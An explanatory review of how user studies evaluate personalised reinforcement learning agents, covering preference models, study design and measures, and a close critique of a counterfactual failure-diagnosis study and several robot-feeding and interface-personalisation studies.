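# User studies with real people for evaluating personalised reinforcement learning agents

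## Personalised agents and the parts of a user study

A personalised agent is a computer program, often one that controls a robot, adapted to what a particular user wants. Researchers test these agents with human participants, who teach an agent, compare its behaviours, rate it, or try to work out why it failed. The methods come partly from experimental psychology and partly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical score.

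*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot told to "get the fruit". Its makers trained it to fetch apples. One user does mean apples, but her neighbour would accept any fruit. If only oranges are available, bringing one satisfies the neighbour and annoys the first user, while bringing nothing does the reverse. The designers of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with automatic scoring) must choose one meaning of "fruit" to score the robot, so the score will be wrong for one of the two users.

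Users can also agree about the goal but differ about how to reach it, as *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes of robots that give physical assistance. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated robot manipulation, scores finishing the task (the mug is on the table) separately from finishing it as the user asked (with the handle outward, or on a coaster). Li, Tang and colleagues tested π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, without any training on preferences. When the preference concerned motion, such as keeping clear of an object, π0.5 completed 97.5% of the tasks and scored 24.4% for satisfaction. When it concerned skill, such as how to grip or place something, π0.5 completed every task and scored 25%. Both satisfaction figures are about a quarter of the success figure, and a quarter is the lowest mark above zero on the benchmark's scale, so the preferences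 seem to have had little effect on how the robot did the tasks.

A second score helps, but only with preferences that the designers thought of, could put into words and could check by program. People can also disagree with a score that is correct by construction. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips of robot motion, with each clip's score shown. In pairs like those the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip, because high-scoring motion can look clumsy or indirect.

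### Agents, policies and rewards

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action, which leads to a new situation. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick actions. A reward function defines what the agent should achieve by assigning a number to what happens at each step, for example +10 for a delivered apple and −1 for every second spent. The standard objective, as given in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022), is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The two fruit users have different reward functions, so a policy that does well on one may do badly on the other.

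The systematic review *Reinforcement learning for personalization* describes roughly three ways for designers to handle differences between users. They can train a separate policy for each user, which accounts for every difference but may need more data than one person will supply. They can train a single policy that takes information about the current user as input. Or they can sort users into groups and train a policy for each group, which works poorly when the members are less alike than they seemed. The review also found that the number of applications was growing but the share of studies with a realistic evaluation was not.

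Some agents in these studies learn by imitation instead of from reward. In imitation learning, the policy is trained on demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task correctly, and learns to reproduce the demonstrated action in each situation. Fine-tuning means training a finished policy a little further on new data, such as a few demonstrations from its new owner. Peng and colleagues define their problem using states, actions and rewards, but they train their policies by imitation, from as few as ten demonstrations, and fine-tune them the same way. Researchers can still use the reward function in such a study to score the agent, because it specifies what the user is supposed to want.

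### Discrete and continuous control

In a discrete control task, the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Minigrid, one of Peng and colleagues' test environments, is a set of small rooms on a grid in which the agent has six actions that let it move, pick up or drop a key, and use the key on a door. In a continuous control task, an action consists of real numbers. In VIMA, a simulated table-top from the same study, each action is four numbers that set where a robot arm picks up an object and where it puts it down. In the study's simplest environment, an agent crosses a small flat map towards a coloured goal. This task is also continuous, even though it looks like a grid game, because the agent can move any distance in either direction.

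The difference affects which learning algorithms work. Value-based methods estimate the return from each available action and choose the action with the highest estimate, so there must be few enough actions to compare. For continuous actions, Qing and colleagues explain, designers use policy-based methods, which adjust the policy's output directly.

The type of action space also affects what a researcher can ask of a participant. If the agent has six actions, the researcher can pause the game, ask which action comes next, and compare the participant's accuracy with the one in six expected from random guessing. Participants can't predict a robot arm's next action when it consists of four real numbers, so in continuous tasks they compare two clips, demonstrate the motion themselves, or correct it, for instance by pushing the arm.

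Of the ways people can teach an agent, comparing examples of its behaviour takes the least skill. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Atari game players (discrete actions) and simulated robots (continuous actions) from people's choices between clips of one to two seconds. They also taught a backflip this way, which people can recognise far more easily than they can demonstrate. Comparing is also less physically demanding than guiding a robot by hand. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) measured twelve people who answered comparison questions about a robot arm against twelve others who had guided an arm by hand. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparing and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparing and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that could be chance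 with groups that small.

### From choices to a reward function

An answer of "A" or "B" carries at most one bit of information. To get from a pile of such answers to a reward function, researchers have to assume something about how people produce them. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952, which Christiano and colleagues applied to clips of behaviour:

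P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Here R(A) is the sum of the rewards over clip A. Suppose a user's reward function gives 2 points to a clip in which the robot sets the mug on a coaster and 1 point to a clip in which the mug lands on bare wood. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the user picks the coaster clip with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. A gap of 3 points gives 0.95, and no gap gives 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. To learn R, the program adjusts its estimate until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible.

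People make mistakes when they answer, some more than others, and researchers allow for this by multiplying every R by a number β, often called the rationality level. At β = 0 the answers are random, and at β = 3 the coaster is chosen 95% of the time instead of 73%. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same expression describes a noisy demonstrator. Someone who demonstrates a motion is implicitly choosing it from all the motions they could have made, so the denominator becomes a sum over all of those, and a good demonstration is likely but not certain. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high does particular damage to the learned reward function. This makes sense because the program then treats mistakes as preferences. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer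 in ten is random however obvious the choice, so the predicted probability can never exceed 0.95.

This is an assumption about people, and there is evidence against it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a model in which people judge a clip by regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available. In the paper's driving game, a move loses a point, a coin earns one and the goal earns 50. The paper shows two clips from the game, one with the higher total and the other with better driving. Earlier work had found that regret fits people's real answers better. In the paper's own experiments, participants could be trained to come close to following either model, and in some settings rewording the question alone shifted their answers significantly. A learned reward function therefore depends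 partly on the interface people used to answer.

### The parts of a study

Merker and colleagues' experiment has most of the standard parts of a user study. A simulated robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a cluttered table, and the program controlling it has learned from demonstrations that neglected one feature the user cares about. The researchers tested whether the program recovers the user's reward function better when its comparison questions target the neglected feature, and when a short explanation tells the user which feature to look at.

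Twelve people took part, a common number for in-person studies. *Pack It My Way* (2026), a study of robots that pack boxes, also recruited twelve, from a local university, and paid them $15 for about 90 minutes. Online recruitment brings in more people. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, at $12 an hour. Of the 106 people who finished, the study excluded five who had taken more than 100 minutes. In *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, Hoffman and Zhao (2020) point out that online participants are cheaper and more varied than students but may be doing something else at the same time, and that watching a video is a poor substitute for meeting a robot. Merker and colleagues still used simulated clips because people must be free to reject bad motions, some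 of which would be unsafe on a real arm.

Before a study starts, an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) approves the plan, and each participant gives informed consent. Participants then learn the task and the interface, a step called familiarisation, so that researchers don't mistake early confusion for preference. Merker and colleagues told all participants the four goals (keep the mug upright, stay near the table, avoid the laptop, avoid the person) and showed them three good example motions before each condition.

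A condition is one version of what participants experience. Merker and colleagues crossed two kinds of question, targeted and ordinary, with the presence or absence of an explanation, giving four conditions. In a within-subjects design each participant goes through every condition; in a between-subjects design each goes through only one. Hoffman and Zhao favour within-subjects designs where both are possible, because each person serves as their own comparison and the study needs fewer people. The drawback is order effects, since participants learn, tire and lose interest as they go. Counterbalancing spreads these effects evenly across conditions by varying the order from person to person. Merker and colleagues used a Latin square, a set of four orders in which every condition takes every position once. Fatigue still limits how much one person can do, so *CRED* (2026), another study of robot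 trajectory comparisons, kept to three conditions. Counterbalancing also cannot make participants forget the cause of a failure once they have seen it explained, so a study of such explanations may need separate groups.

Objective measures score what participants do, or what an agent learns from them. The main one in preference learning is reward recovery, which is how closely the learned reward function matches the one participants were meant to express. Researchers seldom compare the raw numbers, because the comparison formula depends only on differences between scores. *CRED* correlates learned rewards with true ones, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements* computes the reward lost by acting on the learned function instead of the true one, and Merker and colleagues score the motions that the learned function ranks highest. Each calculation requires a true reward function, which researchers have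 only if they specified it themselves. Participants then have to pursue the assigned goal, and a few outlying results in *CRED* may have come from people who did not follow the instructions.

Subjective measures record what participants report. A Likert item is a statement that the participant rates for agreement, here from 1 to 7. Merker and colleagues paired each positive statement about the questions with a negative one, reversed the negative score and averaged the two. They then used Cronbach's alpha to check that the paired items varied together. According to Hoffman and Zhao, many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.70. The three scales scored between 0.75 and 0.94.

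User studies usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. NASA calls the questionnaire the gold standard and describes its score as a weighted average, but Merker and colleagues used an unweighted one. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, gives it only 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing a scale.

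The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. In Merker and colleagues' study, targeted questions and explanations each improved reward recovery significantly, but participants' final rankings of the four conditions showed no reliable preference. Targeted questions without an explanation clearly outperformed ordinary questions, yet had the worst average rank (3.00, compared with 2.75 for ordinary questions).

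Researchers hold three views about what evidence should decide whether an agent suits its user. Some think the experimenter should assign the preference or plant the fault, because a person or an agent can be marked right or wrong only when the answer is known. Others think people should judge by their own preferences, because participants don't want a goal just because an experimenter gave it to them. A third group thinks most testing should use simulated users, which are programs that answer in place of people, with real people as the final check. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) took this approach. Its assistant learned from a thousand simulated users, and then 34 people compared replies and preferred the personalised one 62% of the time.

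## The case for assigning the goal and knowing the fault in advance

Suppose a household robot drops a mug and its owner says it failed because the mug was made of glass. She may be right, but nobody can check by inspecting the policy, because a neural network keeps no readable record of why it picked an action. An experimenter can instead take a policy that works, change one thing in the scene so that it fails, and ask participants what went wrong. Because the experimenter knows what was changed, they can mark each answer right or wrong. Assigning the goal lets them also mark answers about what the user wants. For example, a participant who has been told that the user wants the yellow goal is wrong to say that the colour doesn't matter.

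If researchers know the agent's fault in advance, they can compare explanations by how many participants correctly identify the fault with each one, as well as by how many like it. If they also assign everyone the same goal, then when two participants disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. Participants pursuing their own preferences might disagree only because they want different things.

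The experimenter can also change the goal while keeping the scene the same. She tells one participant that the user will accept any goal and another that the user wants the yellow one, and both watch the same agent miss the same yellow goal. The right answers differ, so someone who always calls colour irrelevant will be wrong on half of these tasks. This experiment can't be run on people's own preferences, because an experimenter can't assign those at random.

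Peng and colleagues presented the fullest example of this approach at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. In their procedure, DFA (diagnosis, feedback, adaptation), a person sees how the scene would have to change for a failed agent to succeed and says whether that change should matter. The agent is then retrained on the answer. All their tests used planted faults and assigned preferences.

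### Task-relevant and task-irrelevant concepts

Policies often fail when they encounter something their training did not include, a problem known as distribution shift. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, a robot trained in the factory to pick up ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its new owner asks for a glass one. This is a state shift, because the scene has changed. In a reward shift, the goal has changed, as with the apple-fetching robot whose owner would accept any fruit.

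An agent can therefore fail because it has the wrong goal or because it can't carry out the right one. *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (Peng, 2023), a thesis on the same framework, treats this distinction as central to the problem. A 2022 precursor, *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, tested whether people could tell the two kinds of failure apart. Its agent displayed a mask over the image to show which parts the policy relied on. Participants identified the type of failure significantly better with the mask than from the agent's actions alone. But a mask over a mug can't show whether the mug's colour or its material caused the failure, so the 2023 study used counterfactuals.

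In this work, a concept is a visible property of an object, such as its colour or shape. A concept is task-relevant if changing it should change the desired actions, and task-irrelevant otherwise. This depends on the user's reward function, so only the user can settle whether a concept is relevant. If she wants every mug handled alike, material is irrelevant, and the robot can handle a glass mug with the actions it already knows for ceramic ones. But if she thinks of the glass object as a cup, the robot should not bring it when she asks for a mug, so material is relevant.

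The distinction is useful because a program can create more training data by varying any concept that doesn't matter, a technique called data augmentation. A robot that has only seen someone pick up a white mug may learn that all mugs are white, and teaching it otherwise by hand could take thousands of demonstrations. "I want to demonstrate with just one mug," Peng says in *A faster way to teach a robot*, an account from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department. If the user says that colour is irrelevant, the program can generate many versions of that one demonstration, each with a different colour of mug.

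### From a failed run to a retrained policy

DFA first runs the policy in a new scene and asks the user whether it succeeded, since only the user knows the goal. If the run failed, the user demonstrates the right behaviour once in the same scene. DFA then searches for the smallest edit to the scene that would have made the policy act as the user did.

To search for edits, the program needs a description of the scene that it can change. Peng and colleagues describe each scene as a list of the objects present and the value of each concept for each object (a goal is present, and its colour is yellow). An editor can change a value, remove an object or add one. A generative model, which is a program that produces images, then turns the edited list back into a picture for the policy to act on. The program doesn't know which colours or shapes the policy met in training, so it has to try edits and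 watch what the policy does. Formally, it looks for the edit Δφ that solves this problem:

minimise Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s′)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s_cf)ᵢⱼ]

subject to |a_t(cf) − a_t(h)| < ε at every step t

Here s′ is the starting scene in which the agent failed, and s_cf is the same scene after the edit. Φ turns a scene into its list of concepts, with i indexing the object and j the concept. The term in square brackets equals 1 for each entry that differs between the two lists, so the first line minimises the number of changes. In the second line, a_t(h) is the action the human demonstrated at step t, and a_t(cf) is the action the policy takes at that step in the edited scene. These two actions must stay within a small tolerance ε of each other at every step, measured by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their components.

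2D Navigation, the simplest of the study's environments, shows how this works. The policy learned from demonstrations in which a white agent starts at the top left and takes 20 steps to a goal at the bottom right. Suppose the goal was red in training but is yellow at test time, and the agent wanders off. The user demonstrates the right path with 20 moves of (1, −1), each one unit right and one unit down. With the yellow goal, the policy's first move is (0.3, −0.9), which differs from hers by 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. If the tolerance is 0.1, that gap is far too large. Changing the goal to green or blue leaves gaps of about the same size. Changing it to red makes the first move (1.02, −0.97), a gap of 0.05. If the other 19 moves also fall within the tolerance, the program has found a counterfactual with a single edit.

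The program now shows the user both runs, the failure with the yellow goal and the success with the red one, and asks whether the goal's colour should matter. If the assigned preference is "go to any goal", the right answer is no. The program copies the demonstration once for each of the four colours, keeping the 20 moves and repainting the goal in every frame. Fine-tuning on these copies teaches the policy to cross the map whatever colour the goal is.

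If the assigned preference is "go to the yellow goal", the right answer is yes, because this user did not ask for a run to a red goal. The program then makes no copies and fine-tunes on the single demonstration. If a participant answered no by mistake, the program would make copies that train the agent to head for red, green and blue goals as well. Under either preference, the program then runs the policy again, and the cycle repeats until the user reports success.

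Copying a demonstration works when the goal's colour changes, because the goal stays in the same place and the demonstrated actions stay correct. It would not work if the goal's position changed, because reaching a different corner takes different moves. The largest of the three environments has 29 shapes and 81 colours, so if neither shape nor colour matters for an object, one demonstration can cover 29 × 81 = 2,349 versions of it.

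### The planted faults

The three environments, all simulated, differ in their action spaces and in how many concepts a participant has to consider.

| Environment | Actions | Objects | Concepts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation | Continuous: distance moved in two directions | Goal, distractor | Colour (4 values) | Within a set radius of the goal after 20 steps |
| Minigrid | Discrete: 6 actions | Key, door, goal, distractor | Colour (4 values) | Goal reached within 35 steps |
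| VIMA | Continuous: 4 numbers for picking up and placing | Object to move, goal object, up to two distractors | Shape (29 values), colour (81 values) | Object placed within a set radius of the goal |

Peng and colleagues planted three kinds of fault. Some tasks changed a concept of an existing object, such as the colour of the key in Minigrid. Others added a distractor, an extra object that the agent had not seen in training. The rest changed something outside the list of concepts, for instance by moving the goal in 2D Navigation to the bottom left. In these tasks, no change to the listed concepts can make the policy match the demonstration, so the search finds no counterfactual and the correct diagnosis is "none of these concepts".

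The assigned preference determined whether a change to an object was relevant. In VIMA, "put the green object on the goal" makes the moved object's colour relevant, and "put the object on the bowl" makes the goal object's shape relevant. A distractor, however, counted as relevant only if it stood in the agent's way. Such an obstacle matters to every user, so the changed-object tasks are a better test of whether people take a particular user's preference into account.

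### The pilot and the main study

Before the main study, five people each tried five randomly drawn VIMA tasks without any counterfactuals. They had to select the concepts relevant to each task, and none did better than chance. An answer was correct only if it contained all the relevant concepts and no others. If the candidate concepts are the shape and colour of two objects, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets and only one is right.

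Two of the five participants selected too many concepts. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", the relevant concepts are the shapes of the two objects, but they also selected the colours. They said they weren't sure how the concepts would affect the robot, so they included everything. The other three selected too few. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the goal's colour but left out its shape. The goal they saw was a pan, and it didn't occur to them that the robot might later face a goal of another shape.

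Peng and colleagues concluded that people need help to diagnose a failure. The pilot supports a slightly different conclusion, because participants listed what matters for a task, and someone who does that badly could still be good at working out why an agent failed at it.

In the main study, the researchers asked 20 people directly what had caused an agent to fail. Participants were aged 18 to 35 and took part in person at MIT, and only 10% had worked with machine learning. In each environment, a familiarisation phase first explained the task, the concepts and their values, counterfactuals, and what each type of shift looks like. Participants then did 12 tasks (three in 2D Navigation, three in Minigrid and six in VIMA), divided equally among the three kinds of fault. In the baseline condition, they watched the failed run, named the concept or concepts they thought had caused the failure,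 and judged whether those should matter for the assigned preference. In the experimental condition, they answered the same questions after seeing a counterfactual. The researchers collected 240 responses in total.

For a changed object, a correct response had to name both the right object and the right concept. For a distractor, it had to include every visible concept, which in VIMA meant both colour and shape. Under the first rule as worded, someone who ticked several wrong concepts along with the right one might still be marked correct. Any such leniency would have mostly helped people in the baseline condition, who had more reason to hedge, so it can't explain the main result.

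Participants given counterfactuals were significantly more accurate in all three environments (p < .001 in each). If counterfactuals made no difference, a gap that large would turn up in fewer than one in a thousand studies. That figure assumes the answers were independent, which repeated answers from the same people are not. In Peng and colleagues' bar chart of accuracy rates, the gap is widest for VIMA. That makes sense because VIMA offers up to eight concepts to blame, while 2D Navigation offers only two (the goal's colour and the distractor's).

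The second result is that participants applied the preference they were assigned rather than accepting every edit the program proposed. When the preference made the changed concept relevant, as in "go to the blue object", they correctly rejected the counterfactual with a red object 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly between these tasks and the matching tasks in which the concept was irrelevant (p < .001 in every environment).

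Together with the pilot, this suggests that people are much better at judging one proposed change than at listing everything that matters. MIT EECS quotes Peng as saying that "humans are so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning". The 79% figure is good, but about one answer in five was wrong even with the goal written out in plain words, and each wrong answer would have taught the agent to ignore something its user cared about.

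Finally, the researchers fine-tuned policies in four ways and tested each policy on ten new tasks drawn from the assigned preference. The first method used no human feedback and augmented concepts at random. The second used feedback as accurate as the baseline answers, the third used feedback as accurate as the answers given with counterfactuals, and the fourth always augmented the correct concept. The more accurate the feedback, the fewer demonstrations the policy needed to do well.

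### Testing the design

Peng and colleagues call their experiment between-subjects, which would mean that some participants saw counterfactuals and others did not. The results section likewise compares "users who received counterfactuals" with users who saw only the behaviour. But in the procedure, participants watch the failure and answer questions, "next" see a counterfactual, and then answer the same questions again.

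It is unclear from the figures whether the two conditions had separate groups or everyone saw both. The total of 240 responses favours separate groups, because 20 people doing 12 tasks would give 480 if each answered in both conditions. But the 79% suggests that everyone saw both. Eight of the 12 tasks could be relevant or irrelevant, and the researchers made half of them relevant. If all 20 people saw counterfactuals, they judged about 80 relevant tasks between them, and 63 out of 80 is 79%. With ten people there would be 40 such tasks, and no whole number out of 40 rounds to 79%. The paper also has at least one error in its figures, since it reports that 24% of participants had a technical background, which is 4.8 people out of 20.

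If the same people did answer twice, some of the improvement may have come from getting a second try at the same failure. Counterbalancing can't fix this, so the usual remedy is a control group that watches the failed run twice and answers twice without any explanation. Still, a second look seems unlikely to account for the whole gap in VIMA, where participants have so many concepts to choose from. A within-subjects design would also suit a study with only 20 people.

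A more serious doubt is whether the accuracy score measures understanding. The program has already found the cause by the time a participant sees the counterfactual. The two scenes differ in one respect, so the participant can name the cause by spotting the difference, without understanding anything about the policy. On the four tasks where the fault lay outside the list of concepts, the lack of a counterfactual was a strong hint that the answer was "none". Peng and colleagues can fairly reply that a user who wants a working robot needs the right diagnosis and doesn't need to understand neural networks. Even so, the experiment shows only that people can read this type of explanation, not that they could predict the agent's next failure.

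The list of concepts also made the task easier. Participants chose from options that included the true cause in two thirds of the tasks, and they had already seen an example of each type of fault. A real owner whose robot fails in a cluttered kitchen has no such list and may wonder about the lighting, a reflection or the battery. The list is defensible because marking requires a shared vocabulary. If participants had answered in their own words, the researchers would have had to decide whether "it was too shiny" means "material", and the answer key would have been much less useful. The pilot also shows that the list didn't make the problem trivial.

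An oracle, a program that already knows the correct behaviour, supplied every demonstration, although Peng and colleagues note that in real use, users would give the demonstrations. If participants had given their own, a bad diagnosis could have come from a confusing counterfactual or a clumsy demonstration, and the researchers couldn't have told which. Using the oracle also meant that everyone got an explanation of the same quality.

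But the search depends heavily on that quality. It accepts an edit only if the policy stays within ε of the demonstration at every step, and a person steering by hand will speed up, pause and wobble. In the worked example, one demonstrated move of (0.8, −1.1) would put the policy's (1.02, −0.97) outside the tolerance. The program would reject the correct edit, find no counterfactual and point the user towards a cause outside the list. The researchers mention that the program could compare whole trajectories instead, which would probably allow for small differences in timing, but they did not test that with human demonstrations. The oracle also limits what they can say about effort. MIT EECS reports that training with the method took less of a person's time, but no person gave demonstrations in the study, which measured effort by the number a policy needed.

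Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment used participants' answers only in aggregate. They took the share of correct responses in each environment, augmented the correct concept at that rate, and augmented at random otherwise. If, hypothetically, 70% of responses had been right, the program would have used the correct concept in 70% of cases, regardless of who had given which answers. Counterfactuals had raised participants' accuracy and accurate augmentation helps, so it was nearly settled before training that the policy with counterfactual feedback would land between the baseline and the policy with perfect feedback.

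One reason to use group rates is that each person gave only a handful of answers per environment, so policies trained for each individual would have varied a great deal by luck. Group rates also let the researchers do as many training runs as they want, and the results still show how much the agent gains from an improvement in accuracy. The drawback is that real mistakes are not random. In the pilot, people erred in consistent ways, such as adding colours or forgetting shapes, and a policy trained on one person's consistent errors could turn out worse than one trained on scattered errors at the same rate.

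The comparison also lacks a condition that would show what the human adds. The fine-tuning tests covered only tasks in which the changed concept was irrelevant. On those tasks, a program could skip the participant, assume that any concept its search finds is irrelevant, and augment it. If the search found the planted fault, this program would do as well as perfect feedback. It would go wrong only on tasks like "go to the yellow goal", where a person's judgement would help because the program would train the agent to accept every colour.

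Peng and colleagues state several limits that come more from the method than from the experiment. DFA needs a list of concepts that covers at least some of the causes of failure, and an image editor that can change each one. Both may be hard to obtain in a cluttered home. A user can say that one colour matters or that none do, but can't say that blue and green are fine and red is not. The search is also exhaustive and relies on privileged information about the order of the objects. In 2D Navigation, only three other colours are available for the goal. In VIMA, changing one concept of one of the two main objects allows 2 × (28 + 80) = 216 edits, and changing two at once allows tens of thousands. The researchers reduce the number of edits by first checking whether an object's presence affects the policy, and they suggest learning from earlier tasks which edits to try first.

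The study also took place entirely in simulation, although MIT EECS reported plans for real robots. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, applied a related idea to a physical robot arm.

Peng's thesis argues for involving people early because Peng expects users to be the final judges of a robot's performance. In the experiment, though, participants judged on behalf of an imaginary user, whose assigned preferences fitted into one short sentence. Later work from the same group suggests that real preferences are seldom so simple. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues write that what matters in a task depends on the user's preference, which may be hard to describe or impossible to spell out fully in words. Demonstrating the preference doesn't fully solve this problem, because people often struggle to convey everything they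 want in a few demonstrations, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*.

The instruction "Go to the yellow goal" probably makes the participant's job easier than it would be at home, because a participant can check a red goal against it in a second. An owner who has never thought about whether she minds drinking from the glass mug has to decide on the spot, and she may give a different answer tomorrow. The argument for running the easy test first is that a method that fails when the goal is written on the screen has little chance with a goal that nobody has put into words. Showing the goal also lets the researchers know that wrong answers on relevant tasks were mistakes. If participants had judged by their own preferences, the same answers could have come from people who didn't mind about the colour.

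## The case for letting participants judge by their own preferences

Researchers who want participants to judge by their own preferences start from the point that, outside an experiment, someone who doesn't care about the goal's colour isn't making a mistake. An agent that went to the red goal would suit her well. Personalisation concerns what a particular person wants, but a participant with an assigned goal only compares the agent's behaviour with a sentence on a screen. Her answers show how well she follows instructions, and how well the agent learns from someone who is following them.

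Assigned goals also leave out whatever the experimenter didn't think of. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets people tell a feeding robot in their own words how it should change. The paper gives the example "The robot's path to my mouth is too direct." An experimenter writing goals for this robot would probably list speed and spilling, but could easily miss the curve of the spoon's path. People also hold some preferences more strongly than others, and may care a lot about the spoon's speed but very little about the sauce. They have no such feelings about an imaginary user's wishes, so a study with assigned goals can't show which failures people would put up with.

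Experimenters also have little basis for correcting participants about whether a robot's behaviour suits them. If a participant says that the robot feeds her too abruptly, the experimenter has no correct answer to compare that with. She can be wrong about why the robot moved as it did, because that is a fact about its policy, so the argument doesn't extend to diagnosing faults.

Without an answer key, researchers have to rely on what people say about an agent and what they do with it.

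### Ratings of satisfaction and personalisation

The most common approach is to let people use an agent and then ask them to rate it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, did this with eight people and a robot arm that brought a spoon to their mouths. The researchers had already trained a policy for the basic task. Each participant compared ten pairs of movements on the physical arm and another 190 pairs on video. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model to learn a separate reward function from each person's 200 answers.

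They then used each reward function in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning retrained the policy to score higher on that person's reward function. The new method, PbARL, kept the policy unchanged and trained a second network to adjust its actions, with a penalty for changing them too much. Each participant had three trials with each of the two personalised policies and the basic one, in random order, and rated satisfaction and personalisation from 1 to 5.

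PbARL scored significantly higher than both alternatives on both questions. Participants rated the policy from ordinary fine-tuning more personalised than the basic policy but no more satisfying. Wang and colleagues think it had learned people's wishes, such as slowing down for a cautious user, but had become worse at feeding, for instance by stopping the spoon too far from the mouth. Their simulations fit this explanation. For a cautious user, ordinary fine-tuning cut the success rate at feeding from 90% to 69%, while PbARL cut it only to 83%.

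This is a good reason to ask participants about both personalisation and satisfaction. If they had been asked only about personalisation, ordinary fine-tuning would have looked like a success. Satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown that it had adapted to people at all.

The PrefCLM study, which the same group submitted in July 2024, used the same feeding task with ten participants. Each participant first said how they would like the robot to feed them. Several language models then wrote short programs to score the robot's movements by those wishes, and the combined scores took the place of the participant's answers to the comparison questions. Three times during training, about two hours apart, the participant tried the current policy on the real arm and commented on it, and the language models revised their programs. Participants rated the final policy as more satisfying and more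 personalised than one trained the same way with a single language model (p < 0.01 for both). They also rated it as more satisfying than the basic policy.

The PrefCLM participants didn't know which policy was running. This matters because someone who has given a robot three rounds of advice may want to believe that the advice changed its behaviour. The PbARL paper reports a random order but doesn't mention hiding the policies' identities.

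Neither study gave anyone an agent trained on somebody else's answers. Without that comparison, a high rating may only mean that the agent moves in a way nearly everyone likes. A language model asked to score feeding movements will probably reward smoothness whatever the participant says, and a smoother robot would get better ratings from all ten people. The personalisation question doesn't settle this, since participants can't easily tell whether a pleasant movement came from their own comments.

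*Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whose preferences matter. Its agents perform a discrete control task, adapting a website by choosing from a short list of changes to its layout, font size, colours and so on. In an earlier experiment, the group had trained one model on the experimenter's preferences and used it for every participant. Satisfaction and engagement did not differ significantly from those with a fixed website. In the 2025 study, 33 master's students in Valencia each trained their own agent by comparing clips of changing websites, about 250 times on average. Satisfaction then averaged 6.90 out of 10 with the personal agent and 5.93 with a fixed website (p < 0.001). Engagement averaged 3.41 and 3.18 out of 5 (p = 0.016).

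The own-preference view predicts this pattern, but the evidence is indirect. A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the two kinds of agent differ. In a direct test, each student would use and rate both their own agent and a classmate's, with the agents unlabelled.

The Valencia figures also show why researchers shouldn't compare one person's ratings with another's. After allowing for the type of website and the other conditions, 76% of the remaining variation in satisfaction came from differences between students. Some people rate almost everything highly, so a 7 from one student may mean the same as a 5 from another. All three studies dealt with this by having each person rate every agent.

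### Choosing between two agents

A head-to-head choice avoids the rating scale. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen and Parker (2021) asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, how a robot should cross a grid map. The robot could aim for a short route, a safe one, or one that collected many packages. A program calculated the best route for any weighting of these aims, so the policy was planned rather than learned.

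The researchers measured each participant's weights for the aims in four ways. Participants typed in percentages, rated the importance of each aim, compared the names of the aims in pairs, and compared pictures of routes that were each best for one aim. The four methods can give the same person different weights, so the researchers kept a range for each aim that covered all four results.

Participants then saw two routes on each of three maps, one that fitted their weights and an arbitrary one that didn't. They were told that both came from their preferences. They chose the fitted route 71%, 59% and 60% of the time on the three maps, or in 190 of 300 choices overall, and rated it as more accurate and more satisfying.

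That is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance, but not by much at 63%. If people recognised the route made for them in some cases and guessed in the rest, they would need to have recognised it only about 27% of the time to produce this result. We can't tell from the choices alone why people picked the other route in the remaining 110 cases. The weights may have been wrong, the two routes may have seemed equally good, or people may have cared about something outside the three aims, such as the number of turns.

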